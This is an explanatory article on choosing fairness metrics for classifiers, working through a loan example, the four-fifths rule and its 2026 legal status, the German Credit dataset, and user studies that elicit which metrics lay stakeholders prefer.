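# Choosing fairness metrics with the people affected: how stakeholders pair metrics with features, and why their choices shift with context

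## Fairness metrics, features and thresholds

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from a social worker. A fairness metric is a formula that measures how differently such a model treats groups of people, or similar individuals. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of these metrics at 109, with more than 20 in wide use. Many of them conflict, meaning a model can satisfy one only by violating another, so someone has to choose which to use.

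An AI expert usually chooses the fairness criterion for a model. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also tried letting stakeholders choose. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, but in practice most of those asked are decision subjects, the people the model is used to evaluate, who usually have no training in AI. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out which fairness criterion a person holds. The results are hard to follow without knowing what options the participants had, and these are easiest to explain using the example of a loan office.

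### A loan classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. A lender's classifier sorts applicants into two classes, approve and refuse, using features such as savings, job, age and the purpose of the loan. The lender tests the model on old cases, each of which has a ground-truth label recording the real outcome, here good credit or bad credit. Approving someone who will repay is a true positive, and approving someone who will not is a false positive. Refusing someone who would not have repaid is a true negative, and refusing someone who would have is a false negative.

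Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B are creditworthy. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates, and most of the problems discussed below arise because base rates differ. In each group, a model approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants and 10% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, approved (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
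| Creditworthy, refused (false negatives) | 12 | 6 |
| Not creditworthy, approved (false positives) | 4 | 7 |
| Not creditworthy, refused (true negatives) | 36 | 63 |
| All approvals | 52 | 31 |

### Comparing groups

Group fairness means that some rate is equal across groups, and the metrics differ in which rate they compare. Ŷ = 1 denotes an approval, Y = 1 a creditworthy applicant, and G the applicant's group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of applicants in group A who are approved.

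Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, compares approval rates and nothing else:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The example model fails, with 52% against 31%. The calculation doesn't use ground-truth labels, which appeals to people who distrust the labels but is a drawback to those who trust them.

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among creditworthy applicants only, which is to say the true positive rates:

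P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here the model passes exactly, at 80% in both groups. Predictive equality makes the same comparison among the applicants who are not creditworthy, and so concerns the false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The model passes again, at 10%. Equalized odds requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality, so the model satisfies that too.

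The outcome test runs in the other direction. It starts from the people the model approved and compares the share who turn out to be creditworthy:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Among approved applicants, 48 of 52 in group A repaid (92%), compared with 24 of 31 in group B (77%). Economists have long used this comparison to look for prejudice, because if the approved members of one group repay more often, the lender may have held that group to a stricter standard. By this reasoning, the same 200 decisions support a complaint on behalf of group A, based on repayment rates, and one on behalf of group B, based on approval rates.

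Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates among applicants who are alike in some "legitimate" feature L, one that everybody accepts as a proper ground for the decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every value l

People can disagree about which features are legitimate. For credit rating, Luo and colleagues give the credit amount as their example, while *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) names credit history and employment status. Suppose 60 out of 100 people in group A and 30 out of 100 in group B have steady jobs, and the model approves 80% of those with a steady job and 10% of those without. Conditional statistical parity then holds with respect to employment, although the overall approval rates are again 52% and 31%. This has the same form as equalized odds, with employment in place of the ground-truth label. If group B has fewer steady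 jobs because employers discriminate, the metric doesn't count that discrimination when employment is treated as legitimate.

### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict in the example is a matter of arithmetic. Call the base rate p, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. The approval rate of a group is then

p·t + (1 − p)·f = f + p·(t − f)

which for this model is 0.1 + 0.7p, giving 0.52 for group A and 0.31 for group B. If two groups have the same t and the same f, their approval rates can match only when their base rates match or when t equals f. A model in which t equals f approves good and bad risks at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. Equalized odds and demographic parity are therefore incompatible for any useful model once base rates differ.

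The outcome test collides with equalized odds for a similar reason. Among the people approved, the ratio of good risks to bad is

p/(1 − p) × t/f

In group A this ratio is 1.5 × 8 = 12, which matches the 48 good approvals and 4 bad ones in the table. In group B it is about 3.4. If t and f are the same in both groups, the two ratios can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no false approvals.

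Satisfying one metric can make others worse. To reach demographic parity by raising approvals in group B, the lender needs 52 approvals there, but the group has only 30 creditworthy people. Even if the lender identified all 30, it would have to approve 22 others, which would raise the false positive rate in group B from 10% to 31% and leave only 58% of the group's approvals good. To satisfy the outcome test, the lender could instead cut the false positives in group B from 7 to 2. Then 24 of 26 approvals would be good, the same 92% as in group A. But the false positive rates would be 10% in group A and 3% in group B, so equalized odds would no longer hold, and the approval rate in group B would fall to 26%, half that of group A.

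Two papers made the point general. Both appeared amid a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending: journalists at ProPublica had shown in 2016 that false positives were far commoner among Black defendants than among white ones, and the vendor had answered that a high score was about equally reliable for both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, dealt with numerical scores. A score is calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% turn out positive. They proved that a score cannot be calibrated within each group and also give both groups the same average score among actual positives and the same average among actual negatives, except where base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*,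 treated yes-or-no decisions, with the formula

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

where v is the share of positive predictions that prove correct, the quantity in the outcome test. This is the ratio above, rearranged. Groups that share v and differ in p cannot also share both t and f.

These theorems concern exact equality. When groups have similar base rates, a model may come close enough to satisfying several metrics at once for practical purposes, which raises the separate question of how close is close enough.

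### Comparing individuals

A model can treat groups equally on average and still treat individuals arbitrarily. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, and the studies mostly use two metrics for it.

Consistency takes each applicant i, finds the k most similar applicants (the nearest neighbours), and compares the decision on i with the average decision on the neighbours:

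consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |, with j running over the k neighbours of i

An approved applicant with four approved neighbours out of five adds 0.2 to the sum, and a score of 1 means that every applicant gets the same decision as all their neighbours. The metric's weakness is that someone has to decide which features make applicants "similar" and how heavily each counts towards the distance. If gender counts so heavily that every applicant's neighbours share their gender, a model that approves all men and refuses all women gets a perfect score.

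Counterfactual fairness is the requirement that a person would have got the same decision had he or she belonged to another group. Matt Kusner and colleagues, who introduced it in 2017, defined it with a causal model, a set of equations for how some features bring about others:

P(Ŷ with G set to A | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ with G set to B | X = x, G = A)

X stands for the person's other features. To evaluate the right-hand side, one infers from x the background factors specific to this person, changes the group, recomputes every feature the group influences, and then runs the classifier.

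User studies usually use a simpler test, best called a flip test, which changes one feature, holds all the others fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. Luo and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness this way, though the wording in their *EARN Fairness* is closer to the original definition, referring to "a counterfactual world" in which the individual belongs to a different demographic group.

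A lender can pass one version and fail the other. For example, a lender might approve anyone with savings of at least €2,000, in a country where career breaks leave every woman with €600 less than she would have had as a man. A woman with €1,800 is refused. Changing her gender but not her savings doesn't change the decision, so the lender passes the flip test. Under the causal definition, she would have had €2,400 as a man and received the loan, so the lender fails. If the lender credits every woman with an extra €600 before applying the limit, it satisfies the causal definition but fails the flip test, because a man with €1,800 is refused and a woman with €1,800 gets a loan.

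A model that never receives a feature automatically passes the flip test for that feature. The flip test is therefore close to unawareness, the rule that a model is fair if it is not given the feature. Study participants who choose "counterfactual fairness" may be endorsing something much closer to unawareness than to the causal definition of Kusner and colleagues. The causal definition has a drawback too, because people can disagree about the causal model and data alone seldom settle the disagreement.

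### Features, metrics and thresholds

Luo and colleagues break a fairness assessment into three decisions: whom to protect (the choice of features), how to protect them (the choice of metrics), and to what extent (the choice of thresholds).

The features usually come from anti-discrimination law. Age, gender and race, for example, are protected features under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A sensitive feature is not strictly covered by law but is closely tied to one that is. Foreign-worker status is sensitive because it can reveal race. Having a telephone or wanting the loan for a car is an unprotected feature. In the formulas, G can be any feature that divides applicants into groups, whether or not it is protected. A numerical feature such as age or income must first be divided into bands, and where the cuts fall can alter the result. Subgroup fairness applies the same metrics to combinations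 of features, such as young women. The groups shrink quickly as features are added, since ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 combinations.

Choosing a feature for a fairness test is separate from deciding whether the model may use it. The test concerns outcome fairness, which is about the model's results, while the decision about use concerns procedural fairness, which is about how the model reaches them. A person can believe that a bank should never see an applicant's gender and also want to know whether women get fewer loans, but the bank needs the gender data to find out.

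A feature-metric pair is a feature and the metric chosen to test it. Experts usually apply one metric to every feature, but lay people often choose differently when given the chance.

The fairness threshold is the largest departure from the metric's ideal value that a person will accept. Luo and colleagues report two conventions among experts, a ratio between group rates of at least 80% and a difference of at most 10%. The two can give opposite results. Approval rates of 95% and 80% pass on the ratio (0.84) but fail on the difference (15 points), while rates of 10% and 5% fail on the ratio (0.50) but pass on the difference (5 points). The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. With approval rates of 95% and 80%, one group is refused four times as often as the other. The loan example fails both conventions for demographic parity, with a ratio of 0.60 and a gap of 21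 points. If a study participant says that "10% unfairness" is tolerable, the answer is hard to interpret without knowing what the 10% is a percentage of.

### The four-fifths rule

The 80% ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted jointly in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally take it as evidence of "adverse impact" if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (EEOC, 1978). Although the guidelines cover employee selection, writers on fairness often treat the ratio as a general legal standard. In *EARN Fairness*, for example, Luo and colleagues call a demographic parity ratio of 0.8 "a pivotal fairness threshold according to US law".

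The four-fifths rule covers hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, not bank lending. The Guidelines expressly exclude discrimination by age and disability. Four-fifths is a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants untypical. For example, if an employer hires three of ten applicants from one group and five of ten from another, the ratio is 0.60, but such small numbers prove very little. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can also defend the procedure by validating it, for instance with data showing that a test predicts job performance.

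Its legal standing is now in doubt. In May 2023, EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) still cited the Guidelines when discussing how existing rules on adverse impact may apply to hiring tools that use AI. Title VII is the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. On 9 June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the opposite position. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written at the request of the EEOC's chair, declares the Guidelines unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, and it acknowledges that the Guidelines were in effect when it appeared. Such opinions guide the executive branch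 but do not bind the courts.

The agencies have begun to act on it. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations with effect from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though such dates are only targets. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims over unequal effects after rescission because, as the National Law Review points out, these claims rest on Title VII itself. Rescission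 would remove the EEOC's endorsement of the Guidelines' numerical threshold, which a study of credit decisions only borrows as a convention.

### The German Credit dataset

Much of the research with lay participants uses one set of loan records, the German Credit dataset. It labels 1,000 cases as good or bad credit and has 20 features, including savings, job, credit amount, the purpose of the loan and whether the applicant has a telephone. It is small enough to show to a person in a single session. Studies of this dataset most often test sex and age, with women and people under 25 as the protected groups, although the four-fifths rule leaves out age even in employment. Some researchers also include foreign workers.

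The data are also old. The statistician Ulrike Grömping went back to the German sources in 2019 and found that the loans date from 1973 to 1975, with amounts in Deutsche Mark. The dataset covers only loans that a bank granted, so it has no outcomes for people the bank turned away. Of the 1,000 loans, 700 are good and 300 are bad, so a model that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time. The share of bad loans is far higher than the bank's actual share because bad loans were oversampled.

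Grömping also found errors in the documentation that most researchers rely on. The dataset has no separate field for gender, only one that combines it with marital status, and the code documented as "female" covers single men as well as women who are or have been married. Luo and colleagues followed common practice and extracted gender from this field, so their gender gaps do not accurately compare women with men. Their study may still show which metric people prefer for gender, but this is a reason not to draw conclusions from the gaps participants saw. The codes for foreign workers were reversed, so 963 of the 1,000 borrowers appeared to be foreign when only 37 were. A test set of 200 cases, the size Luo and colleagues showed participants, would include about seven of those 37. Changing one decision among seven people moves their approval rate by 14 percentage points, more than the 10%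 convention allows.

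## The case for asking the people affected

### What experts do by default

The usual practice is to test a few legally protected features with a single metric and the 80% ratio, as *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) also describes. According to Luo and colleagues, some teams pick from their organisation's standard set of metrics or reuse the ones from an earlier evaluation.

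The count of 109 metrics comes from a survey by Hort and colleagues (2022), *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They collected 341 publications on bias mitigation, which means altering a classifier's training data, training procedure or output to make it fairer. The 324 publications with experiments used two metrics on average, and 45% used just one. Demographic parity was the most common metric, with 136 publications measuring it as a difference between groups and 60 as a ratio. Equal opportunity appeared in about 90 and equalized odds in about 50. Individual fairness was rarely measured. Four publications used consistency and four used the causal version of counterfactual fairness.

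The choice of features is just as narrow. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of group fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, most often sex and race or ethnicity, and 19% used socioeconomic features such as income or insurance. None tested fairness by disability status, although many laws protect disabled people.

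These figures describe researchers, who often work with a few old datasets (97 of the 324 experimental publications used German Credit). Companies may be even less systematic. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners who worked in 23 countries. Only one described using fairness metrics to work out what requirements a system should meet, while eleven relied on handling the data, such as by balancing classes or removing outliers. Ten consulted stakeholders or experts, but they mainly mentioned supervisors, clients and colleagues.

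### Reasons to ask someone else

Since the metrics conflict, choosing one means deciding whose complaint to leave unanswered. A statistician can calculate that demographic parity in the loan example would mean lending to at least 22 people who will not repay, but whether that is acceptable is not a statistical question. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) similarly argues that someone who measures a wide range of metrics for an impact assessment must still decide which ones deserve attention and justify that choice for the particular application.

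That argument shows that the choice needs reasons, but not that the people affected have to supply them. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) add an argument from legitimacy in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*. They say that even a well-designed system needs the wider community's acceptance to do any good.

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) studied 33 practitioners and found that they had trouble choosing metrics and deciding which groups to compare. This weakens the case for leaving these choices to experts, though better guidance might help them as much as a panel of borrowers would.

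People who live with a system's decisions may also know of harms that its developers have never thought to measure. To look for such harms, Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 people at Stanford Health Care about three AI tools, which were designed to cut unnecessary laboratory tests, detect a rare heart condition and predict readmission to hospital. The interviews revealed 11 groups at risk, including patients with limited English, who may misread the instructions they take home and end up back in hospital. None of the 73 published studies had used language proficiency as a feature.

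But patients named only three of the 11 groups: people with limited English, people with low incomes or unstable housing, and people from outside Stanford. Staff also named some of these, and clinicians and developers named the rest. A doctor pointed out, for example, that patients on blood thinners may need several more days of tests even when their results look stable. So the Stanford interviews are good evidence for asking more people, but only partial evidence for asking lay people.

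### Boston's school start times

A school timetable is the usual example of a system that failed because the public rejected it. In 2017 Boston's public schools held a contest to redesign their bus routes. The winning team, from MIT, then extended its algorithm to school start times, which affect how many buses the city needs. The district wanted teenagers to start later and young children to get home before dark. It also wanted to save money and to share the good start times more equally between racial groups.

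The plan did very well on equality. Under the old timetable, white pupils were the only group whose most common start time was between 8 and 9 a.m., and only 39% of them started then. Under the new plan, about 54% of every major racial and ethnic group would have started then, as the law professor Ellen Goodman recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). This is demographic parity, with a start in that window as the favourable outcome.

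The plan also changed 84% of the schools' start times, some by two hours or more. Some young children would have gone from a 9:30 start to a 7:15 start. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and the district shelved the new times about two weeks after the school committee approved them. It kept the new bus routes, which cut about 50 buses.

Boston's consultation reached about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff and included 17 community meetings. But according to The Regulatory Review, the district didn't explain clearly how the changes would affect families' days, and families had no chance to try out the model. Parents and students quoted in the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students* complained of a lack of transparency and dismissed equity and savings as excuses.

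Cheng and colleagues criticise the plan's design because it did not account for families with children at several schools, especially lower-income parents with inflexible working hours. Comparing start times by race could not have revealed that problem. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan on similar grounds, although its schedule was more equal by race.

Joi Ito reads the protest differently. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he describes putting his name to a newspaper article against the plan, then having second thoughts when the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, though white families made up about 15% of the school system. Ito suspects that the families who stood to gain from the plan were paying less attention. If so, a district that just follows the loudest objections may keep an unequal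 timetable.

San Francisco changed its school start times in 2021 with help from two members of the MIT team. This time, according to UVA Darden, the business school where one of them now works, district officials had a spreadsheet in which they could tick constraints and see the best remaining schedules. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year, and a survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. Parents had not used the tool, so the people affected can accept a system without making the choice themselves. But the comparison with Boston is rough, because a new state law required later starts and San Francisco's pupils were learning online when the district drew up the timetable.

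### Anti-discrimination law as a default

A defender of current practice can reply that the public has already decided, through elected legislatures, which features deserve protection. Courts can enforce those decisions, and a few dozen workshop volunteers have no comparable authority. The law also protects people who would never come to a workshop, even where most of their neighbours are prejudiced, and developers can know in advance what they will have to answer for.

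The law also limits what anyone may do with a metric. A lender that measures approval rates by gender may not be allowed to equalise them by giving women a lower cut-off. Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly prohibited US employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In US lending, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally stop lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages. Many lenders therefore have to estimate applicants' groups before they can calculate any metric. The federal retreat from liability for unequal effects extends to credit, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove that liability from the rules.

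Under the UK's Equality Act, a lower cut-off for women would normally count as direct discrimination against men. Good intentions are no defence, though the Act allows some positive action. A neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

EU law makes the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out different insurance premiums for men and women, even where statistics supported a difference. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, bars discrimination in consumer lending on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, disability and property. It also keeps sensitive data such as ethnicity and health out of credit assessments. The EU's AI Act makes an exception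 that lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

None of this determines which metric the lender should use. The four-fifths rule comes closest, but it covers only US employment. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2021 that courts in Europe judge disadvantage case by case, without a fixed statistical threshold. A lender that follows the law still has to decide which rates to compare and whether to test features that the law leaves out. Asking the people affected can inform both decisions, but their answers don't permit the lender to drop a protected feature or to pursue a popular metric by unlawful means.

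### Guided choice by experts

Another option is to let experts choose the metric but require them to reason through the choice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites several published decision diagrams and rules of thumb for this, but warns that how people express their requirements affects which metric they end up with.

The best-known diagram is the fairness tree in Aequitas, an auditing toolkit that began at the University of Chicago. The user first decides whether the concern is who gets selected or who suffers from errors. If it is errors, the next question is whether the decision punishes people or assists them. For a punitive decision such as detention, the tree leads to metrics based on false positives, because the worst mistake is to punish someone wrongly. For assistance, it leads to metrics based on false negatives. A lender who regards a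 loan as assistance would compare how often creditworthy applicants in each group are refused. This metric is called equal opportunity, and the example model would pass it.

The Fairness Compass, which Boris Ruf and Marcin Detyniecki of the insurer AXA published in 2021, is a similar decision tree. Its questions include whether a policy calls for equal outcomes and whether ground-truth labels are available. Unlike choosing a metric out of habit, following the tree gives outsiders a record of the reasoning.

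A loan is not simply assistance, though, because someone who can't repay may be worse off for having received it. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, argue that no standard metric is appropriate everywhere, and that in some situations none of them is. Their web tool builds a metric from the user's answers to six questions:

1. How much does the decision maker gain or lose from each outcome?
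2. How much do the decision subjects gain or lose?
3. Which groups should be compared?
4. What gives people an equal claim to consideration?
5. Is the aim equality, or some other pattern, such as doing the best for the worst-off group?
6. How much of the decision maker's benefit should be given up for fairness?

The loan example shows how much depends on the second and fourth answers. Count a refusal as 0 and take the average benefit per person:

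| Value of a loan to the applicant | Whose benefit counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loan +1 | All applicants | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Repaid +1, defaulted −1 | All applicants | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Repaid +1, defaulted −5 | All applicants | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| Repaid +1 | Creditworthy applicants only | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The top row is demographic parity and the bottom row is equal opportunity. In the third row, default is so harmful that group B would be better off on average if the bank lent it nothing. Raising the group's approval rate by lending to more bad risks would make things worse.

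This is a serious alternative to asking people which metric they prefer, because it replaces an obscure technical question with several plainer moral ones. But someone has to choose values such as −1 or −5, and borrowers who have defaulted know what a default does to a household, while a data scientist has no special knowledge of it. An expert could therefore ask the people affected about harms and derive the metric from their answers, although guidance about benefits and harms can change what people choose.

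Hertweck and colleagues also applied the tool to COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. They found some decision rules with different cut-offs for Black and white defendants that improved both fairness and results on the decision maker's goal. They caution that such cut-offs do not make COMPAS fair, since an audit cannot repair a racist justice system. A lender or employer that copied the method would also face legal limits on treating groups differently.

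### Objections to participation

People may prefer a metric because it is the easiest to understand or because it favours them, so their preference doesn't show that the metric is fair. For loans, *Measuring the right thing* suggests instead choosing the metric that has the greatest effect on people's financial situation. Which metric that is is an empirical question that a poll can't answer.

Supporters of participation can argue for it without claiming that preferences make a metric fair. They can treat what people say as evidence about harms, in which case people's reasons matter more than which metric they prefer. Cheng and colleagues note that critics fault earlier elicitation methods for failing to capture those reasons, and their own method combines an interactive tool with an interview. Supporters can also argue that where reasonable people disagree, those who bear the consequences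 have a claim to decide. This second argument is more demanding because it depends on who was asked and whether anyone is bound by the answer.

The people asked may also share the prejudice the test is supposed to detect. If most borrowers think the young are irresponsible, they may see no reason to test for age, and a majority vote would leave young applicants unprotected. Legal minimums deal with this only for features the law covers. For the survey and workshops in *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) sought out groups that earlier research had identified as at risk from AI, including migrants, women and LGBTQ+ people. This approach gives more weight to those most likely to suffer discrimination, but it requires researchers to know in advance who is at risk, and the Stanford interviews suggest that they often don't.

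An organisation may also consult people about a system it has already decided to use, then present their involvement as approval. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. Gibin and colleagues link this risk to how much power participants have, using four levels that Fernando Delgado and colleagues distinguished in 2023. In consultation, participants help improve the user's experience. In inclusion, their values go into the design, and in collaboration, they decide on the system's features. Only ownership allows them to take part throughout and decide what the system is for.

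By that standard, asking people to choose a metric gives them limited power. They can say how a bank should check its credit model, but not that it should stop using one. In a laboratory study, there may be no bank to act on the answers. To address the objection, an organisation could commit beforehand to what it will do with the results and include abandoning the system among the options. Expert audits are open to the same abuse. Hertweck and colleagues hope to make such abuse harder by having auditors publish and justify every choice.

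Participation also takes time, often without pay. Sloane and her co-authors note that machine learning already depends on much unacknowledged labour, such as labelling images, and they want organisations to recognise participation as work and pay for it. The interviews at Stanford lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Deliberative polling, which Ito suggests for cases like Boston's, brings a representative group of residents together for several days. Parents with inflexible jobs, whom the Boston plan would have hurt most, would find it hardest to attend. Payment would help some of them. Asking fewer people would take less time overall, but a group small enough to interview at length, such as the 12 parents and social workers in the study by Cheng and colleagues, is too small to represent a whole county's families.

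## Inferring a metric from people's choices

To save time, participants can compare two models or rate different ways of dividing money without ever seeing a formula. The researcher then works out which metric best fits their answers. This suits people who can recognise unfair treatment but couldn't define it. However, the researcher has to make assumptions about how a person's idea of fairness turns into an answer.

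### Twenty questions about two algorithms

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 people for each of two scenarios through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Algorithms predicted whether defendants would commit another crime in one scenario and the risk of skin cancer in the other. Each test showed ten hypothetical people with their race, gender and true outcome, alongside the predictions of two algorithms. The participant said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why. The two algorithms always had the same overall accuracy, so participants couldn't use it to choose between them.

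The researchers had four candidate metrics. In the crime scenario, these were:

- Demographic parity: the algorithm predicts reoffending for the same share of each group.
- Error parity: it is wrong about the same share of each group.
- False discovery parity: of those it expects to reoffend, the same share in each group do not. This is the outcome test, stated in terms of mistakes.
- False negative parity: of those who do reoffend, it misses the same share in each group.

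Each metric starts with a probability of 25%. After every answer, a program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each metric's probability by the chance that someone who holds that metric would have given that answer, then rescaling so that the four add up to 100%. To estimate that chance, the program calculates how unequal each algorithm is according to the metric, using an inequality index E that is zero when the groups are equal. It assumes that a person who holds the metric names algorithm 1 with probability

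e^E₁ / (e^E₁ + e^E₂)

The more unequal algorithm is therefore the likelier answer but not a certain one, which allows for slips.

Suppose this probability is 0.7 for demographic parity, 0.5 for error parity and 0.4 for each of the other two, and the participant names algorithm 1. Demographic parity rises from 25% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 35%, error parity stays at 25%, and the others fall to 20% each. Six such answers in a row would raise demographic parity to 83%, above the 80% cutoff the researchers used to match a participant to a metric.

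The program also chooses each next test from 9,262 possibilities, picking the one whose answer is expected to do most to concentrate the probability on a single metric. A test that all four kinds of people would answer alike doesn't help identify the metric. In simulations, identifying a metric took at least 600 answers when the tests came in random order but about 20 when the program chose them, so participants were given at most 20 tests.

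The researchers later repeated the experiment with 50 participants and a different list of metrics, which left out demographic parity and added two others. The table gives the share of participants matched to each metric in both versions.

| Metric | Crime | Cancer | Crime, second list | Cancer, second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | not on list | not on list |
| Error parity | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
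| False discovery parity | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| False negative parity | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| False positive parity | not on list | not on list | 32% | 18% |
| False omission parity | not on list | not on list | 0% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

Demographic parity beats the other metrics on the first list by a wide margin. This surprised the researchers, who had expected error rates to matter most for crime and equal accuracy to matter most for medicine. The result varied little with participants' gender, race, age, education or politics, although 74% of them were liberals, compared with 33% of Americans.

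Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four metrics to apply, because a participant can ignore the true outcomes and just count predictions. One participant whose choices matched it explained a choice by writing, "It expected only black females to reoffend." To test whether the difficulty of the other metrics explained such matches, Srivastava and colleagues calculated all the disparities for 20 people in each scenario. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. So difficulty probably doesn't explain the crime result, but it may explain part of the cancer result. Demographic parity does less well in studies that explain the metrics and ask people directly, such as *EARN Fairness*, where Luo and colleagues found considerable support for counterfactual fairness and consistency.

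The first list also left out an important metric, false positive parity (predictive equality), which was the basis of ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. The researchers added it only when they removed demographic parity, so no version tested the two against each other. They read the many unmatched participants in the second version as further evidence for demographic parity. That is plausible, but the second list was also longer, which makes it harder to single out one metric in 20 tests.

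A separate survey asked people to choose among three algorithms with these accuracies:

| Algorithm | Overall | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| B | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| C | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave more weight to overall accuracy when the stakes were high (skin cancer or jail time) than when they were lower (flu symptoms or bail). But algorithm C achieves equality by serving both women and men worse than algorithm A does. Someone who chooses A over C may care a good deal about women's health and see no benefit in making everyone worse off.

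### Choosing between imperfect models

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, presented participants with the conflict between metrics more openly. They asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to compare two models for deciding which defendants should get bail. Bar charts showed two properties of each model for Black and white defendants. One model equalised the first property but not the second, and the other did the reverse.

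Participants compared models on four properties: accuracy, the share of defendants granted bail, the share mistakenly denied bail, and whether the model used race. For example, a participant might choose between a model that was 61% accurate for both races but mistakenly denied bail to 45% of one and 24% of the other, and a model that mistakenly denied bail to 35% of each race but was 79% accurate for one and 53% accurate for the other. Pairing the four properties gives six trade-offs. Each came in two versions, depending on which race had the worse figures, and about 40 people saw each version.

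Only three of the 12 versions produced a statistically significant preference:

| Trade-off | Group hurt by the unequal rate | Preferred equal mistaken denials | Preferred the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken denials or accuracy | White | 54% | 15% |
| Mistaken denials or accuracy | Black | 57% | 18% |
| Mistaken denials or bail rates | White | 47% | 16% |

The rest were unsure. In each of the other nine versions, at least 24% of participants favoured each side.

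A mistaken denial of bail is a false positive here, because the model wrongly predicts that the defendant won't turn up for trial. It corresponds to refusing a creditworthy applicant, so equal rates of mistaken denial are what the loan example calls equal opportunity. Equal bail rates are demographic parity. The experiment by Srivastava and colleagues did not compare these two metrics. In the bail comparison, demographic parity lost to equal opportunity when the unequal rate hurt white defendants and showed no significant lead when it hurt Black defendants.

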